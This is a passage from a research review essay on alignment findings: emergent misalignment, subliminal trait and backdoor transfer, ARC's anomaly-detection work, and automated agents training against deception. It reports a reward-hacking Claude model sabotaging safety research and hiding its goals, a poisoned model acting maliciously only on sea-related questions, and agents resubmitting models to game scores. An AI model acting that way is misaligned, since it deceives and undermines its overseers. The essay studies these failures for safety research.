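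Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for features representing bad characters inside four models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When they strengthened a single feature in an aligned model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned, and adjusting features in a misaligned model brought it almost back to normal. They traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. Training a model on those pages didn't reliably make it misaligned, but training it on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. It seems unlikely that anyone could have predicted this without running the experiment.

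Some 2026 papers question how much the original finding means. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) trained models on odd but harmless preferences. Of 918 coherent answers from a model trained on aesthetic preferences, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned. That is more than the 4.0% another team measured after training on malicious code, so a low rate alone is weak evidence about whether the training data were malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

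*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. When the lengths were matched, the model could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. The paper calls emergent misalignment brittle, though it also reproduced the basic effect. I think these criticisms together weaken claims about how large and stable emergent misalignment is more than the claim that it happens.

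### Cheating at code and fixes that hide the problem

Nobody would deliberately train a commercial assistant to plant security holes, so in 2025 Anthropic tried something closer to its normal practice, as Evans describes it to 80,000 Hours. It trained a Claude model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, some of which had a loophole that let the model score well without doing the work. As the model learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. When Anthropic had it help with a real safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work. When asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned in writing that it really wanted reward and that people wouldn't like this, then replied that it wanted to be helpful and harmless.

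This is close to what Christiano means by egregious misalignment. He described the outcome in 2018, when he worried about networks that learn to appear helpful in pursuit of another goal. The trigger was surprising, because a developer who knew his account would have had no particular reason to expect loopholes in coding tasks to cause it.

Evans's group also got a surprising result when it tested the obvious remedies. It tried mixing the bad data with much more good data, training the misaligned model further on good data, and telling the model during training that the bad behavior was acceptable in that context. After each of these, the model looked almost fully aligned on ordinary questions but still misbehaved when a question resembled the original bad data.

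In one experiment, researchers trained a model mostly on ordinary recipes, but the recipes with fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. It would have passed a safety test that had no questions about the sea.

Evans also mentions a case that arose unintentionally. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer dangerous requests, to measure what a model without safeguards could do. Some of Anthropic's turned out to be somewhat malicious themselves, rather than just willing to help malicious users. Anthropic didn't release these models, but it was using them to develop new ones.

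### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls, had it continue thousands of number sequences, and removed any sequences that might be connected with owls. They then trained a second model on the remaining sequences. According to 80,000 Hours, the second model showed the same preference about 60% of the time. The team called this subliminal learning.

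Passing a preference for owls from one model to another through numbers works best when both come from the same base model. Numbers from a GPT model did not pass the preference to a Llama model. This is evidence against a hidden message in the numbers, since a Llama model knows much the same associations as a GPT model. Evans's rough explanation is that a change in one part of a network also slightly changes everything else it does, including how it picks numbers. A model with the same base that learns to pick the same numbers then shifts in the same direction and ends up liking owls.

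Evans says he doesn't fully understand why this happens, and that it makes little sense by analogy with people. Somebody who took up birdwatching wouldn't start continuing number sequences differently. This matters for paper tests because a breaker usually invents failures by asking what an intelligent system might do and why, and here there is no reason of that kind to imagine.

Follow-up studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the central result but found that its strength depends on the trait, the task and the model, and that some models don't show it.

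When a student model does pick up traits from unrelated data, they can include more than a preference for owls. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model trained on unrelated data improved at counting letters, from 27.3% accuracy to as much as 59.8%. The paper also reports the transfer of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student learned only from its own writing, without any text from a teacher. A judge with a hidden trait scored each piece. The trait passed to the student in 17 of 46 valid versions of the experiment. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference between this judge's scores and those of a judge without the trait.

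Many proposed safe designs use one model to produce training data for another or to score its answers, and the cheapest choice for both roles is often the same base model. If the first model has an unwanted trait, the second could acquire it even if people inspected all the training data and found nothing wrong. Nobody has shown that this would happen with something as complicated as a plan to deceive, but a breaker who describes such a case now has evidence to support a story that would have sounded far-fetched in 2021.

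### Whether the paper test should have caught them

Christiano's defenders can argue that the game didn't need to predict any of this. A method that works whatever the network learns would also work on a network that had learned to be a villain or to like owls. The breaker usually describes another model that fits the training data equally well, and a broadly malicious assistant can be such a model. Plain training on human ratings had also failed the game years earlier, and that result still looks right. But this defense applies only to methods that survive the game, and nobody has one yet. Developers meanwhile use methods that would fail it, so they need to know how often those methods fail and what triggers the failures.

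Simple cases are quick to check, but they leave out things that can affect how a model generalizes. Emergent misalignment probably depends on the many characters a model has learned from human writing. A Bayes net that tracks a diamond has learned none, so searching for counterexamples with Bayes nets would be unlikely to lead anyone to predict that a model might act like a villain.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano saw a reasonable chance that experiments would turn up "unknown unknowns" that change how people think about alignment, or facts that make alignment easier. He gave this as one reason to do theoretical and experimental work at the same time. So the findings of 2025 don't refute his view, but they make it riskier to put off the experiments.

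Rohin Shah's question about when a failure story is convincing enough is harder to answer. In a longer exchange with Christiano, he wrote out a story that seems to fit every method:

1. The designers fail to consider some circumstance C.
2. The model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in C.
3. C happens, and the model does something terrible.

Christiano said he starts from roughly this story too, then asks what about the rule and the circumstance would make the AI kill people. He keeps adding details to see whether they contradict each other or anything he knows. Since he can't specify a billion parameters one at a time, he stops after a limited number of rounds and accepts the story as plausible. Shah didn't object to this but said he couldn't reproduce the judgment himself.

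Christiano's history suggests how much discretion is involved. He says that when he finished an early article on iterated amplification, he could already tell a story about how it might fail. Yet until mid-2017 he still thought something like it might work without many big changes.

Emergent misalignment is an example of Shah's difficulty. If somebody had said in 2024 that a model trained to write insecure code would start to praise Nazis, most people would have thought this unlikely, judging by Evans's survey. It would have counted as plausible under Christiano's low bar, because nothing known at the time contradicted it. But so would many other stories that have never come true, and the game gives us no way to rank them.

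This supports the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's view that experimental alignment work is easier to evaluate than conceptual work. People who disagree about the effect of training on the insecure code can train a model and check the result. Others can then repeat the experiment, as many did, and catch errors such as the difference in answer length. There is no comparable way to settle a disagreement about whether a story is plausible. The advantage shrinks when the question concerns AI much more capable than today's, because researchers must also argue that results from a small model will carry over.

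### What the Alignment Research Center did next

Early in 2022, ARC first invited outsiders to play the builder by offering prizes for training methods that might solve ELK. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but the contest didn't produce a solution.

Later that year its researchers began work on another approach, which they called mechanistic anomaly detection. They would ask whether the predictor predicts a diamond on camera for the usual reason, instead of training a reporter to answer questions. In all the trusted examples, the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a plan makes the camera show a diamond for a different reason, the owner should reject the plan, even without knowing the reason. This approach does not depend on a reporter generalizing well, but it requires a precise account of what "the usual reason" means inside a neural network.

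ARC looked for that account in what it calls heuristic arguments. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu started from the common mathematical habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason not to. Suppose two parts of a network each fail on 1% of inputs. The first estimate of how often both fail is 0.01%. If someone notices that both parts tend to fail on the same dark images, they raise the estimate, much as Eckhardt and Lee's variance term does for pairs of programs. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can be wrong, but it should improve as people notice more of the network's structure.

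The center's team for testing dangerous capabilities became a separate organization, METR, in 2023, and Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The center's theoretical work continued and turned to rare events. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways to estimate how often small models produce very unlikely outputs. Methods that searched for the inputs most likely to cause an output did better than methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activations, and both did better than plain sampling.

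This work leads to a plan, described by an ARC staff member, to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behavior is low enough. Progress on the theory still looks slow compared with the size of real systems. In 2026, ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, partly as a challenge, because researchers couldn't yet fully explain even some of these. If the plan succeeded, a developer could learn that one method carries a 1% risk and another a 99% risk without waiting for the failure to happen, which the original game doesn't allow.

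### What transfers to tests the researcher never saw

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read earlier research, propose methods, train a small model for about half an hour at a time and compare scores.

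The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method makes no progress on even one of them, so the agents couldn't do well by mastering a single benchmark. They report that the best methods closed 26% of the gap for flattery, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking.

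They also kept one benchmark per problem hidden from the agents. On all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Methods chosen partly for their hidden scores also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat the untrained model almost every time in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. This is better evidence of generalization than most of the studies of easy and hard questions provide.

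When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over. This is another example of the equal-fit problem, because a model can score higher on one deception test either by becoming more honest or by learning what that test rewards. Using several tests with different formats rules out more of the wrong solutions.

Scores for following detailed instructions fell on all ten problems. The drops were within the margin of error, but the samples were so small that even a drop of about 10 points could fall within it. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported method.

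The benchmarks were hidden only from the agents. The experimenters knew which problem each one measured and could score the answers, and they name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task much harder to supervise. They also point out that if nobody has identified a failure, it has no benchmark and the agents have nothing to improve. The poisoned fish recipes show how narrow such a failure can be, since a hidden test would catch that model only if somebody had thought to include a question about the sea.
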